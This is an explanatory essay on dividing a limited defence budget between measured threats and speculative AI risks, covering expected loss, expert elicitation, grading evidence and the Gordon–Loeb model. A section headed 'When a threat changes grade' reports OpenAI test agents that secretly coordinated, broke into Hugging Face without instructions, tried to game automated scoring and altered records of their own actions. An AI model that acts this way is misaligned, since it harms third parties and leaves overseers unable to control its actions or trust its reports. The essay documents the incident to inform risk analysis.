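# Dividing a defence budget between measured threats and speculative AI risks

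## The decision and the terms it needs

An organisation that defends itself or others against harm has to choose which threats to defend against, because its budget can't cover all of them. A measured threat has enough recorded incidents and losses to estimate how often it occurs and how much damage it does. For example, banks know roughly what payment fraud costs them each year, and insurers have records of ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's data until it pays. A speculative threat has few or no recorded cases, so any estimate of its likelihood or size rests on argument, tests or expert judgement. Artificial intelligence has added threats of this kind, such as an AI system that helps a novice make a biological weapon, or AI systems that escape human control. "Speculative" describes the evidence for a threat, which may or may not be real.

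The problem is how to split one limited budget between measured threats and speculative AI risks. "Defence" here means any protective spending, from fraud-detection software to AI safety research.

### Three people with the same problem

A company's security chief faces this problem every year, usually with a budget that has grown only slowly. ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* put the average rise in security budgets for 2026 at 5%, and 58% of respondents called their budgets insufficient for AI-related risks. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*, the organisations in one benchmark spent 0.75% of revenue on security in 2025, up from 0.57% the year before. The security chief and the chief executive may also disagree about which risks are most serious. In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, security chiefs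 still ranked ransomware first and supply-chain disruption second, while chief executives ranked fraud first and AI vulnerabilities second.

A foundation's grantmaker faces the same difficulty, though the losses would fall on other people. Medicine that protects a child through the malaria season costs between $5 and $6.50 a year in several African countries, and researchers can estimate how many deaths it prevents. A grant for research into AI catastrophe might do more good or none at all, and no count of deaths will soon show which. *Cost-Effectiveness*, a statement of method from the large American funder Coefficient Giving, warns that models can overvalue what is easy to measure.

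Government budget officials routinely pay to prepare for things that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a question from 2024 in which the United States terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that defence planners work in a similar way. They may disagree about how probable a war over Taiwan is, but they plan for one anyway.

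These three people can correctly assign different losses to the same AI threat because they are responsible for different victims. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to produce, that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. The company counts its own losses but the official has to count everyone's, so a threat that deserves little of the company's budget may deserve a good deal of the state's.

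### Expected loss, and what to do without a probability

Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, summed over the possible losses. Suppose a company faces a 20% chance each year of a break-in that costs $5 million and a 1% chance of one that costs $100 million. Each contributes $1 million, so the expected loss is $2 million a year, although in most years the company will lose nothing.

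Expected loss is useful because it puts frequent small losses and rare huge ones on one scale. Funders make the same calculation with benefits. Coefficient Giving asks each grant to produce about 2,000 units of benefit per dollar, where one unit is the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A near-certain 3,000 units and a 10% chance of 30,000 both meet that standard, and their expected values are about the same. But if a $100 million loss would bankrupt a company, it has good reason to treat a small chance of that loss as worse than frequent small losses with the same expected total, and it may want to pay more than the expected loss suggests to avoid it.

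All of this assumes that the probabilities are known. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called that situation risk and distinguished it from uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown. Many later writers call the second situation ambiguity. The standard example uses two urns, one with 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A bet on drawing red from the first urn is a risk, and the same bet on the second is ambiguous. People tend to prefer the first urn, a preference called ambiguity aversion. In a defence budget, it can shift money towards measured threats simply because they have been measured.

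*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research institute RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of the three is enough. With speculative AI threats, all three can be in dispute at once. Two specialists may disagree about whether more capable systems will tend to escape control, how likely that is this decade, and how much weight a planner should give to people not yet born.

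Carpenter and colleagues think that even this understates the problem with the most advanced AI, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. They compare AI with a new drug, where a regulator worried about liver damage already knows what it looks like and how much harm it does, and needs to learn only how likely it is at a given dose. They sort harmful AI events into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that nobody has yet imagined. A planner who gives an AI threat a budget line has already imagined it, which moves it into the second group. Harms can also become measurable with effort. By Carpenter and colleagues' account, medicine needed more than a century of shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems before drug harms could be counted, so today's measured threats were not always measurable.

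### Two ways to be wrong

A defence budget can waste money on a threat that never arises or leave a country unprepared for one that does. Sarma and colleagues explain why one might worry about each mistake, using the example of artificial general intelligence (AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people).

One argument for preparing early is that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too soon. If dangerous AI systems arrive in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, they will go into use without safeguards, and everyone will later see who failed to act. If they don't arrive until 2050, those who spent early will still have testing facilities, trained staff and monitoring systems that are useful for other purposes.

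The reply is that early spending does harm nobody sees. Money spent on speculative scenarios can't be spent on present problems. Poorly designed rules favour large firms that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the research that people never began. Sarma and colleagues add that the argument from lopsided losses, taken to extremes, would justify almost any precautionary budget, since a planner can defend each further purchase by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

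That last objection is especially strong when the total budget is fixed. The case for early action rests on a comparison between being prepared and being unprepared, which omits the ransomware attack that the same money would have stopped. Sarma and colleagues advise looking first for spending that is useful in many futures and, for security policy, planning on the shorter of the plausible timelines. That is sensible, but a budget holder who has bought everything useful in every future will probably still have money left and will have to choose where to spend it.

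Waiting for better evidence may not solve the problem, because of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early risk entrenching measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious damage. Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to researchers' inability so far to reliably test or explain the systems, and to developers keeping much of what they know to themselves, neither of which will change simply because time passes.

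The dilemma is harder for some AI threats than for others because the evidence varies. Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed material published before December 2025, judged the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. They found mostly modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory for risks that depend on future capabilities. A bank that loses money to voice-cloning fraud every month therefore faces a measured threat, even though the threat involves AI.

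A budget holder also has a little more flexibility than a legislator who must vote for or against a bill, because the budget holder can spend just part of the money on a speculative threat. But spending can become entrenched too. Once an organisation has hired a team and signed a five-year contract, it tends to keep funding the work after the reasons for it have gone.

### Where the last dollar should go

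Economists' standard approach is to divide a fixed budget so that the last dollar spent on each threat averts the same loss. If the last dollar spent fighting fraud averts $3 of loss and the last dollar spent on AI safeguards averts $1, moving a dollar from the safeguards to fraud saves about $2. The planner can keep moving money until the gap closes. This works because the marginal return, the loss that the next dollar averts, usually falls as spending rises, since planners fund the cheap, effective measures first.

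Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, illustrates how a foundation uses the rule with a grantmaker who wants to save children's lives and can fund malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa or childhood cancer treatment in the United States. Malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in the region in 2019, while cancers and other tumours killed about 7,420 in all high-income countries, and preventing malaria is cheap. The grantmaker starts with the best malaria opportunities and continues until another dollar there saves no more lives than a dollar spent on cancer. A large enough budget pays for both, with far more going to malaria. Oehlsen applies the method to a global health portfolio, which her employer kept separate from its work on global catastrophic risks. Death counts are available for both diseases but not for a speculative threat, so applying the rule to such a threat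 requires some estimate of its size to calculate the effect of the last dollar spent.

Many organisations instead rank their threats and work down the list. Ranking by size ignores whether money helps. If no available defence works against a threat, an organisation should spend nothing on defences against it, however large the threat is. Ranking by likelihood has the same fault, and it also treats a stolen laptop as more urgent than a ruinous break-in. Neither ranking shows when to stop paying for the first item and start on the next.

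The usual remedy is a risk matrix, a grid that combines a rating for likelihood with one for severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed these grids mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. Where frequent threats tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. Ransomware and AI catastrophe roughly fit that pattern. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that verbal ratings can reverse the numerical ranking of risks and hide the fact that one risk is orders of magnitude larger than another.

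Better scores would not make a priority list a good way to divide the budget. In *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (2009), Cox showed that buying defences from the top of such a list fails to get the most risk reduction for the money when their results are uncertain and correlated. For example, two AI safeguards that rest on the same assumption about how models behave may fail together, and separate scores don't reflect this. Cox recommends choosing the whole set of defences at once, as an investor chooses a portfolio.

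Falling marginal returns may also explain why, in the World Economic Forum survey, chief executives of highly resilient companies rank AI vulnerabilities first, while those of insufficiently resilient ones rank fraud first. The Forum suggests that resilient organisations are more attuned to new risks. They could equally have bought the good defences against fraud already, so that further spending would achieve more elsewhere.

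### The worked budget

To illustrate the rule, suppose an organisation has $6 million a year to spend on two threats. Threat A is measured, and with no defence its expected loss is $16 million a year. Threat B is speculative, and its expected loss is between $1 million and $100 million a year. A range that wide can easily arise, for example from a $1 billion disaster whose yearly probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

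For each threat, the remaining loss is the initial loss divided by (1 + spending in $ millions). The first million spent on A halves its loss from $16 million to $8 million. The second reduces it to $5.33 million and the third to $4 million, so each million reduces the loss by less than the one before. A model of AI-specific security spending in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) has a loss curve of the same general shape.

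Write *a* and *b* for the millions spent on A and B, and *L* for B's initial loss in millions. The total remaining loss is 16/(1 + *a*) + *L*/(1 + *b*). At the margin, a dollar on A averts 16/(1 + *a*)² dollars of loss and a dollar on B averts *L*/(1 + *b*)². Setting the two equal and taking square roots gives

(1 + *b*)/(1 + *a*) = √*L*/4.

Because *a* + *b* = 6, we have 1 + *a* = 32/(4 + √*L*). Anyone who knew *L* could calculate the best split from this formula.

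| B's initial loss, if known | Spend on A | Spend on B | Total loss remaining | Loss averted by the last dollar on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | $5.40m | $0.60m | $3.13m | $0.39 |
| $16m | $3.00m | $3.00m | $8.00m | $1.00 |
| $100m | $1.29m | $4.71m | $24.50m | $3.06 |

If A and B threaten equal losses, the best split is equal. When B's loss is $100 million, an organisation that spent all $6 million on the larger threat would have a remaining loss of $30.3 million, nearly $6 million more than with the best split, because the first dollars spent on A prevent more loss than the last dollars spent on B. For the same reason, the best split still gives B $0.6 million when its loss is only $1 million.

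The last column also shows whether the total budget is the right size. The organisation is spending too much if each dollar averts 39 cents of losses, and too little if it averts $3.06. The case holds the total at $6 million so that only the split can vary. It also assumes, for simplicity, that defences against B work as well per dollar as defences against A, that they work at once, and that money spent on one threat has no effect on the other. Real planners may doubt all three assumptions. With them in place, the only ambiguity is about one number, *L*, which is a much milder condition than deep uncertainty.

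Even so, it is enough to keep the formula from giving a usable answer. A planner who knows only that B's loss lies between $1 million and $100 million cannot tell whether to spend $0.6 million on B or nearly eight times as much.

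## Grading the evidence on each threat

The planner in the worked budget has one number for Threat A and a hundredfold range for Threat B because the two estimates rest on different kinds of evidence. It helps to record the source of each estimate before dividing the money. Most estimates come from one of five sources, which the table lists from firmest to weakest.

| Best evidence available | Example | What a planner can defend |
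|---|---|---|
| Loss records | Payment fraud | A point estimate, corrected for known gaps |
| Observed incidents without loss totals | AI agents that break into another company's computers | A rough frequency and a range for the cost |
| Tests of capability | An AI model that exploits software flaws in a laboratory | That the harm is possible, with a wide range for how often |
| Expert judgement | An AI catastrophe within five years | A range as wide as the experts' disagreement |
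| Argument alone | A failure that one analyst has described and no panel has assessed | A written scenario, with a provisional range at most |

The evidence for a threat's frequency and the evidence for its cost can deserve different grades. A hospital may know how often criminals attack its network but have little idea what a month without patient records would cost. The whole estimate should then get the weaker grade, because it multiplies the two figures and is only as reliable as the less certain one.

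### From loss records to a point estimate

The best-known public loss records for online crime in the United States come from victims' complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI also counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time, recording 22,364 with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses.

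Even these figures are incomplete. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints, with losses of $32 million, or about $9,000 each. That average is too low for a company to budget on because, as the FBI explains, it normally leaves out lost business, wages, files, equipment and the cost of outside help. Some victims report no loss at all, and those who go directly to a field office aren't counted.

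The AI figure is also hard to interpret because the FBI labels a complaint AI-related if it contains a reference to AI. Victims who never noticed that a voice was cloned won't mention AI, so the count misses the most convincing fakes. It may also include scams in which AI was only the sales pitch, such as a fake fund advertised as using AI to trade. Of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud, $632 million was labelled AI-related. The FBI takes this gap as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be right, but the gap could also exist because most of these scams didn't use AI.

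No one knows how much of the $893 million criminals would have stolen without AI. The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints, partly because investment fraud, where losses are large, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints and only 7% of all complaints. Within investment fraud, the averages are proportionally much closer, at about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $118,500 overall. The remaining difference might arise because criminals use AI on richer targets, rather than because AI increases the losses.

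Many budgets can be set without knowing what share of losses involved AI. A bank deciding how much to spend on fraud checks needs to know its total fraud losses. It needs to know the AI share only to decide how much to spend on a defence that works solely against AI, such as a detector for cloned voices.

Threat A illustrates how to turn records into a point estimate. Suppose the organisation already spends $3 million a year on A and has recorded an average of eight incidents a year over five years. Each cost $400,000, including lost working time that the first reports omitted and the finance team added. That comes to $3.2 million a year. An audit then finds that staff report only four in five incidents, so the true number is about ten a year and the loss about $4 million. This is the loss that still occurs with the present defences. On the worked budget's curve, spending $3 million cuts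 the loss to a quarter, so the loss with no defence is $16 million a year.

The last step is the least secure because it uses an assumed curve rather than the organisation's own counts. Five years of records may also contain no losses of the kind that occur once in 50 years. The planner can still defend $16 million as a point estimate if they list each correction beside it for others to challenge.

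### Asking experts for a range

A capability test is harder to turn into an expected loss because it shows only what a system can do in a laboratory. The planner also needs to know how often someone will try, how often the attempt will succeed and what the damage will cost. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND exercise in which researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. This was useful evidence about the models available then, but it did not show what the same teams might do with more time or later models.

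Planners usually have to fill such gaps by asking people. Structured elicitation does this in a way that lets others compare the answers and check them later. A typical procedure has six steps.

1. Define the event and the deadline precisely enough that two people would later agree on whether it had happened. "A serious AI incident" is too vague. "An AI system causes more than $1 billion of damage in one incident before the end of 2030" is much better.
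2. Recruit people who know the subject and people with a record of accurate forecasts, and note who has a stake in the answer.
3. Ask each person separately to spread their probability over several outcomes, from mild to disastrous, and to give reasons. A single best guess hides how unsure they are.
4. Show everyone the anonymous answers and reasons, and let them revise.
5. Combine the revised answers with a mean or median, but keep the individual answers too.
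6. Convert the result into a yearly figure and set a date to ask again.

The Delphi method repeats the anonymous exchange over several rounds. Its users hope to clear up misunderstandings without pressing people to agree with the most senior person.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for the kinds of risk they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each of the 24 kinds. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy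 or privacy.

They did this for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continued their existing practices without further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual.

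| Risk | Business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| AI used for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

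Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%.

These figures cover five years, so 21.5% corresponds to about 4.7% a year if the risk is constant. The confidence intervals show how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They are much narrower than the range of individual opinion, and Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. A planner who used 16.9–26.4% as the range for a speculative threat would mistake a fairly stable average for agreement among the experts.

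Adding up the risks is also a mistake, because the same catastrophe could count under several categories. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85% only if the risks were independent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would occur, and they warn readers not to infer it.

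The researchers also caution that their panel of AI risk specialists may worry more than their colleagues and have no particular record as forecasters. They add that their scale puts $100 billion of loss and 1 million deaths at the same level of harm, and has no level for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. The $1 billion disaster behind Threat B would count only as "severe", so the catastrophe figures don't measure its probability. The researchers didn't ask which mitigations would work or what they would cost, so the fall from 21.5% to 12% doesn't show the marginal return on a defence.

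The wording of the question also affected the rankings. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when the researchers asked everyone to name the three risks that most concerned them. The experts also rated harm to AI systems, but the scale described only other kinds of harm, and people interpreted the question in different ways. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts. A planner who gets such answers should rewrite the question before using any of the numbers.

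Threat B's range could come from a smaller exercise of the same kind. Suppose the organisation's advisers agree on the $1 billion cost, but after two rounds their estimates of the disaster's annual probability still differ by a factor of 100. The range is defensible because informed people hold the views at both ends and have written down their reasons. If one adviser can't defend those reasons under questioning, the planner can narrow the range.

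### How accurate experts have been

Other forecasters have given far lower probabilities than the Delphi panel. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, though one of those tournaments set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths, while the panel set it at 1 million. This difference must explain part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

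Past accuracy might help a planner decide whom to believe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate prediction records, to forecast threats to humanity. Its follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't sceptical about all technology.

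Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals did no better than they would have by assuming nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, which is a good reason to ask several people. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so a planner can't settle an argument about catastrophe by siding with whoever did best on the short-term questions.

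More recent forecasts suggest that experts may still underestimate AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. Bazir reports in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* that the panel gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or significantly help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?". Events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so one surprise doesn't discredit the forecast, but this one was in the same direction as the earlier misses.

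The forecasters' record concerns what AI systems can do, with very little on the damage that follows, and faster progress may improve defences as well as attacks. The record therefore doesn't establish that experts also underestimate harm, but it does justify some suspicion of any range whose upper end depends on AI remaining unable to do something for years.

A planner can also ask AI systems for forecasts. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites another leaderboard on which professional forecasters still led individual bots. Researchers can score forecasts only on questions whose outcomes are known, so neither result is strong evidence that AI can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never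 happened.

### Writing the scenario before pricing it

Elicitation works only for events that someone has thought to ask about. Carpenter and colleagues propose identifying more events through a process they call dark speculation. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including what caused each one and what might have stopped it. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each story is and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the estimates, and the teams repeat the process with new and revised stories.

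The mathematics begins with a standard insurance model. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of catastrophes in *t* years and *Z*ᵢ the cost of the *i*-th. The total loss is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*).

If events arrive at a steady average rate and the loss from each doesn't depend on how many there are, the expected loss per year is the rate multiplied by the average loss per event. An analyst who uses only past events will put the rate of anything new at zero. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for this tendency to judge future risks only from experience.

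Suppose underwriters price three separate scenarios. The first would cost $200 million and has a yearly chance of 1 in 50, the second $1 billion at 1 in 200, and the third $5 billion at 1 in 1,000. The expected yearly losses are $4 million, $5 million and $5 million, or $14 million in total, whereas an estimate from the loss records would have been zero. The total is too low if an important scenario is missing and too high if two scenarios describe the same disaster.

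Carpenter and colleagues' analysis supports keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, and so does psychology. Every detail added to a story makes it less probable, but people often find a detailed story more convincing, and its author may be the most convinced. The process should also calm some fears, because underwriters can give a low probability to a story that makes little sense once spelled out.

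The proposal is a model and a design for institutions, with no trial results, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that it can't eliminate deep ambiguity. Its weakest part is probably the pricing. In their precedent, the government asked insurers how much a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta would cost them, but not how likely the attack was. Underwriters learn to judge likelihood from many past claims, and that skill may not carry over to events that have no past claims. A written scenario with a rough price is still useful to a planner, because colleagues can at least see which step they disagree about.

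### When a threat changes grade

A grade can go out of date within months. Until July 2026, the evidence that AI agents might attack an outside company without instructions came mainly from tests and expert judgement. That month, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

The independent evaluator METR investigated at OpenAI's offices. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scoring. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They also researched how to alter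 the records of their own actions, with some small successes. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face and adds that they were running with reduced safeguards.

The evidence is good but incomplete. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. It had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and its data lacked a small part of the activity. METR investigated what the agents did and why, not what the break-in cost. The threat has therefore moved up to the grade for observed incidents without loss totals. One of the investigators called the break-in "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

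A single incident can greatly change an estimate of how often an attack will happen. Suppose a planner thinks an attack of this kind is equally likely to have a yearly rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. A year with an attack is 100 times more probable at the higher rate, so one attack moves the odds from even to 100 to 1 in favour of that rate. A year without an attack moves them only to about 10 to 9 in favour of the lower rate. This small change from a quiet year is one reason waiting does so little to resolve the evidence dilemma.

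After July 2026, it is very hard to argue that AI agents attack outsiders only when told to, so the planner should raise the estimated rate of uninstructed attacks. The estimated probability of a $1 billion disaster should probably rise too, but by much less, because such a disaster would require further steps that nobody has observed.

A threat's grade can change without any major event. In 2025 the FBI began to record references to AI, which produced a national loss total for AI-related fraud. Evidence can also weaken with age. Tests on an old model may not apply to its successor, and five years of fraud records are a poor guide if criminals changed their methods last spring. A planner should date every grade and review it after a major incident or a new generation of models.

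### How OpenAI sorts its risks

AI developers face a similar sorting problem when they decide which dangers should trigger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, OpenAI assesses whether a model has reached a "high" or "critical" level. It stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium", as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). "Research Categories" cover dangers that OpenAI studies without such thresholds, including models that hide their abilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or resist shutdown.

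The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five tests a danger must meet for full tracking. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI can put a danger in the research group because it doesn't understand the danger well enough or lacks good ways to test for it.

There is a practical case for requiring risks to be measurable, since a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, and staff who have to apply it anyway may do so arbitrarily. But a severe danger can then go without firm safeguards because it is hard to test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risk areas. OpenAI's list of risks depends on the purpose of the document. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026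 for European Union and California law, also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Applying a threshold still requires judgement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Being unable to rule out a capability is a much lower standard than showing that it exists. That lower standard makes sense for a safeguard that has to be ready in time, but a planner who treated the announcement as proof of the capability would overstate the evidence.

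The Hugging Face attack did not fit neatly into either group. Breaking into computers belongs to a tracked category, but the agents also got around controls and tampered with records of their own actions, which is closer to what OpenAI had listed for research. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework by 18 August, and puts the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of computing. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for "safety cases", structured arguments from evidence about the risks of a training run. A budget holder who borrows OpenAI's two groups should expect some threats to belong to both and set aside some money for threats that nobody can yet measure.

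## Setting the spend on threats with loss data

With no defence, Threat A would cost the organisation $16 million a year. The organisation should clearly spend something to reduce that loss, but less than $16 million, and the loss records alone don't show how much. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) introduced the model that most later work on this question starts from.

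### The Gordon–Loeb model

The model covers a single period and one body of information, such as a customer list or a company's accounts. The threat probability, *t*, is the chance that someone attacks it. The vulnerability, *v*, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. The loss, λ, is what a successful attack costs. Gordon and Loeb hold *t* fixed, because a firm usually has more control over its own weaknesses than over who attacks it, and they write *L* for *t*λ. The expected loss with no further spending is then *vL*.

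Threat A occurs many times a year, so the expected number of attacks replaces *t*. Suppose criminals make 80 attempts a year, half would succeed against an undefended organisation, and each success costs $400,000. Then *vL* is 0.5 × 80 × $400,000, or $16 million.

If the firm spends *z* on security, an attack succeeds with probability *S*(*z*, *v*), which Gordon and Loeb call the security breach probability function. They make three assumptions about it:

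- *S*(*z*, 0) = 0. Information that nobody can breach stays safe whatever the firm spends.
- *S*(0, *v*) = *v*. If the firm spends nothing, its vulnerability does not change.
- As *z* rises, *S* falls, but more and more slowly, and it approaches zero without reaching it.

They also assume that the firm is risk-neutral, which means that it cares only about the expected result and not about how widely results might vary. The firm then wants the largest possible net benefit, which is the loss averted minus the money spent:

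[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*.

This is greatest where the slope is zero, so the best spend, ẑ, satisfies

−*L* × ∂*S*/∂*z* = 1.

The firm should stop spending when the last dollar reduces expected loss by exactly one dollar. The same marginal reasoning applies to dividing a budget between threats, except that here the firm can keep the dollar instead of spending it.

To get actual amounts, Gordon and Loeb chose two families of breach function:

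- the power family, *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1
- the exponential family, *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1), with α > 0

The same spending averts more loss when α or β is larger. The worked budget uses the power family with α = β = 1 and money in millions of dollars, so Threat A's remaining expected loss is 16/(1 + *z*). The last dollar spent averts 16/(1 + *z*)² dollars of loss. Setting this equal to 1 gives 1 + *z* = 4, so the best spend is $3 million, or 19% of the expected loss. That leaves $4 million of expected loss, and the organisation is $9 million a year better off than with no defence.

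When Threat B was small, the best split of the $6 million budget gave Threat A more than $3 million, because the organisation had to divide the whole sum between the two threats. An organisation free to keep some of the money would have stopped at $3 million.

### Where the 37% limit comes from

For the power family, the stopping condition gives

ẑ = [(αβ*vL*)^(1/(β + 1)) − 1]/α.

The best spend divided by *vL* is its share of the expected loss. If *x* = α*vL*, this share is [(β*x*)^(1/(β + 1)) − 1]/*x*. Its maximum over all *x* is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 25% when β is 1, 30% when β is 2 and 35% when β is 10. As β grows, the maximum rises towards 1/*e*, or about 36.8%.

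For the exponential family, let *x* = −α*vL* ln *v*. The share is then (ln *x*)/*x*, which peaks at 1/*e* when *x* = *e*. So in both families the best spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss.

It looks like a coincidence that two such different formulas have the same limit. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that it holds for any "log-convex" breach function, meaning one where each dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining loss than the dollar before it. The proof is short. Let *R* be the loss that remains at the best spend. The last dollar averts one dollar there, so it removes a fraction 1/*R* of what is left, and every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. Working back from ẑ to zero, the original loss must have been at least *R* × *e*^(ẑ/*R*). It follows that

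ẑ/*vL* ≤ (ẑ/*R*) × *e*^(−ẑ/*R*),

and no number *u* makes *u* × *e*^(−*u*) larger than 1/*e*.

Lelarge also gives a reason to expect such curves. If one safeguard lets through half of all attacks and another, working independently, lets through a third, the two together let through a sixth. If a firm buys the best-value safeguards first, each later dollar removes a smaller percentage of the loss. The argument is weaker for safeguards that share a flaw.

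For any curve in these families, the right amount to spend is at most 37% of the expected loss, and usually much less, though people often repeat the figure as if it were a recommended level of spending. On Threat A's curve, the share peaks at 25% when the expected loss is $4 million, and falls as the loss grows beyond that.

| Expected loss with no defence | Best spend | Share of expected loss |
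|---|---|---|
| $1m | $0 | 0% |
| $4m | $1m | 25% |
| $16m | $3m | 19% |
| $100m | $9m | 9% |

An organisation that spent the full 37% on Threat A would pay $5.9 million instead of $3 million. The extra $2.9 million would avert only about $1.7 million of loss.

A planner can also apply the percentage to the wrong loss. Suppose the organisation already spends $3 million on Threat A, and a consultant suggests spending up to 37% of the $4 million a year it still loses, or about $1.5 million more. On this curve, the organisation should add nothing, because the next dollar would avert slightly less than a dollar of loss.

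### Threats that justify more than 37%

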